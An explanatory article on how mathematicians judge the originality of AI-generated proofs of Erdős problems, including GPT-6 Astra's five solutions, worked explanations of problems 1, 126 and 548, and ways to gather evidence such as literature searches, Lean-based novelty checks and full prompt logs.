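GPT-6 Astra's five solutions on FrontierMath Erdős are also to problems that Bloom considers important. He and Adamczewski compared the repeated solutions, but they describe their comparison as initial and superficial.

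| Problem | Correct solutions | Distinct arguments | First impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Uses linear algebra; Bloom found a more natural version |
| 74 | 6 | 3 | Elementary, built up step by step |
| 126 | 4 | 3 | Elementary and fairly short |
| 548 | 1 | 1 | Surprisingly short and elegant |
| 571 | 1 | 1 | The hardest; its relation to earlier work is unclear |

"Elementary" here means that a proof uses no advanced theory, not that it was easy to find. The three arguments for problem 126 prove different results, showing that the number of primes grows at least as fast as *n* to the power of 1/8, 1/3 and 1/2, respectively.

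This variety makes it less likely that the model was reciting a proof it had seen, since recitation would probably give the same argument each time. But it also suggests that problem 126 was easier than its age implied, because it can be solved in at least three fairly short ways. The two matching solutions to problem 1 are harder to interpret. The model may have been able to find only one approach, or it may have relied on the same source twice.

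Problem 1 is probably the oldest on Bloom's list. Erdős dated it to 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his first serious problem. It asks how small the largest of *n* whole numbers can be if every selection of them must have a different sum. Powers of two work, so for four numbers you could use {1, 2, 4, 8}, where the largest is 8. But {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is only 7.

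Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The best earlier construction brought that fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like, though the proof doesn't give the size of set you would need. Bloom found the argument more natural to describe in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the right setting for an argument is part of judging it, because the idea may already be familiar in that setting.

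Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, shows how hard it can be to tell a new idea from an old technique. A *tree* is a connected network with no loops. The conjecture is that a network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every tree with *k* points, as long as *n* is at least *k*. For *k* = 3, this means that any network with more than *n*/2 links has two links that share a point.

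GPT-6 Astra's proof considers every way of putting the points in order. For each ordering, it counts the later points that are linked to the first one. If the network has *m* links, the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, where the exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one. If some tree with *k* points is missing, a separate argument shows that the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Comparing the two gives

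*m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2,

so a network with more links than this must contain the tree.

Mathematicians have long proved theorems by counting the same thing in two ways. The difficult part is deciding what to count, and mathematicians had apparently missed this choice for more than 60 years. Whether it is a new idea depends on how close earlier proofs of special cases came to it, which specialists still have to work out.

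### Should recombining known methods count?

A strict standard of originality would disqualify much of what mathematicians publish. The MAA article argues that the unit distance proof used approaches people had already explored and written about. The AI's contribution, according to the article, was to suppose that Erdős was wrong and keep applying those approaches until one worked. The article adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

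Readers can also easily underrate a solution once they have seen it. In *AxiomProver solves an open problem*, Nguyễn (2026) asked other Lean users whether another Axiom Math result, a proof of Fel's conjecture, was a big deal. Timothy Chow warned against assuming that a problem with a short solution must have been easy. But he noted that perhaps nobody except Fel had worked on the conjecture, so there wasn't enough evidence to tell whether it was easy or hard. Kevin Buzzard replied that the result was interesting however easy the proof looks, because people now knew an answer they hadn't known before.

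Recombining known methods can reasonably count as research. A mathematician who needs a lemma can use a correct proof whether or not its method is new. Choosing which known tools to combine can also be the hardest part, as it probably was for the unit distance conjecture.

Originality matters more for predicting what AI will do next. If current models mostly combine published methods, they should quickly solve the problems that need only those methods, then make slower progress on the rest. If they can also invent methods, there is less reason to expect a slowdown. We can't tell which is true by counting solved problems while so many of the easier kind remain.

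### What evidence could settle it, and how long does it take?

The quickest way to get evidence is to search for earlier solutions, which took a few hours for problem 333. But Mirsky's result was 79 years old when Soundararajan pointed it out, and the value of a search that finds nothing depends on the searchers and their tools. The idea of a proof is harder to search for than the statement of a theorem, since another field may describe the idea in different words.

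Software could help judge whether a theorem is new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) presents a system that does this after translating a paper's theorems into Lean. The paper also explains why checking Lean's library isn't enough. A trivial theorem may be missing because nobody bothered to add it, and an important one may be well known but appear only in ordinary papers.

Readers would be able to see how much people contributed if they had the complete prompts and logs. Barreto found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when he told it that a problem was unsolved, so he and Price learned to make problems sound easier than they were. Readers would see from a log that this kind of help encourages the model without giving it any mathematics.

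However, logs don't always show who had the idea. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and his colleagues asked a Google system to prove a simple case of a theorem. The proof was clear enough to show them how to approach the general case, and they sketched an argument for the system to complete. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, Vakil asked who that idea was due to.

An evaluator can also withhold the ideas that a model could borrow. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues describe an "AlphaZero Test" that Sarnak proposed in 2026. A theorem prover would have to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without any outside data or theory. Mathematicians proved this conjecture in the 1970s using much modern geometry, so a system that succeeded would have to develop a replacement for that geometry. The test would be very hard to run with a language model, which has already learned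 the theory from its training data.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from experts reading the proof and trying to use it. AI-written proofs make this needlessly slow. They often cover the most important steps too briefly, as in First Proof. Tao complains that they also often don't explain how a result relates to earlier work, which readers need to know to judge originality.

Mathematicians responded unusually fast to the unit distance proof. Nine prominent mathematicians commented on it from the start, and others built on it within days. For problem 1196, Tao, Price and six others wrote *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026) to explain the new proof and its consequences, and they still called the paper a work in progress when they posted it in May. Tao expects the last stage to be the slowest, when mathematicians find the right proof of a result, connect it to related results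 and put it in textbooks.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe Bloom's summaries of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions as placeholders until experts write full papers.
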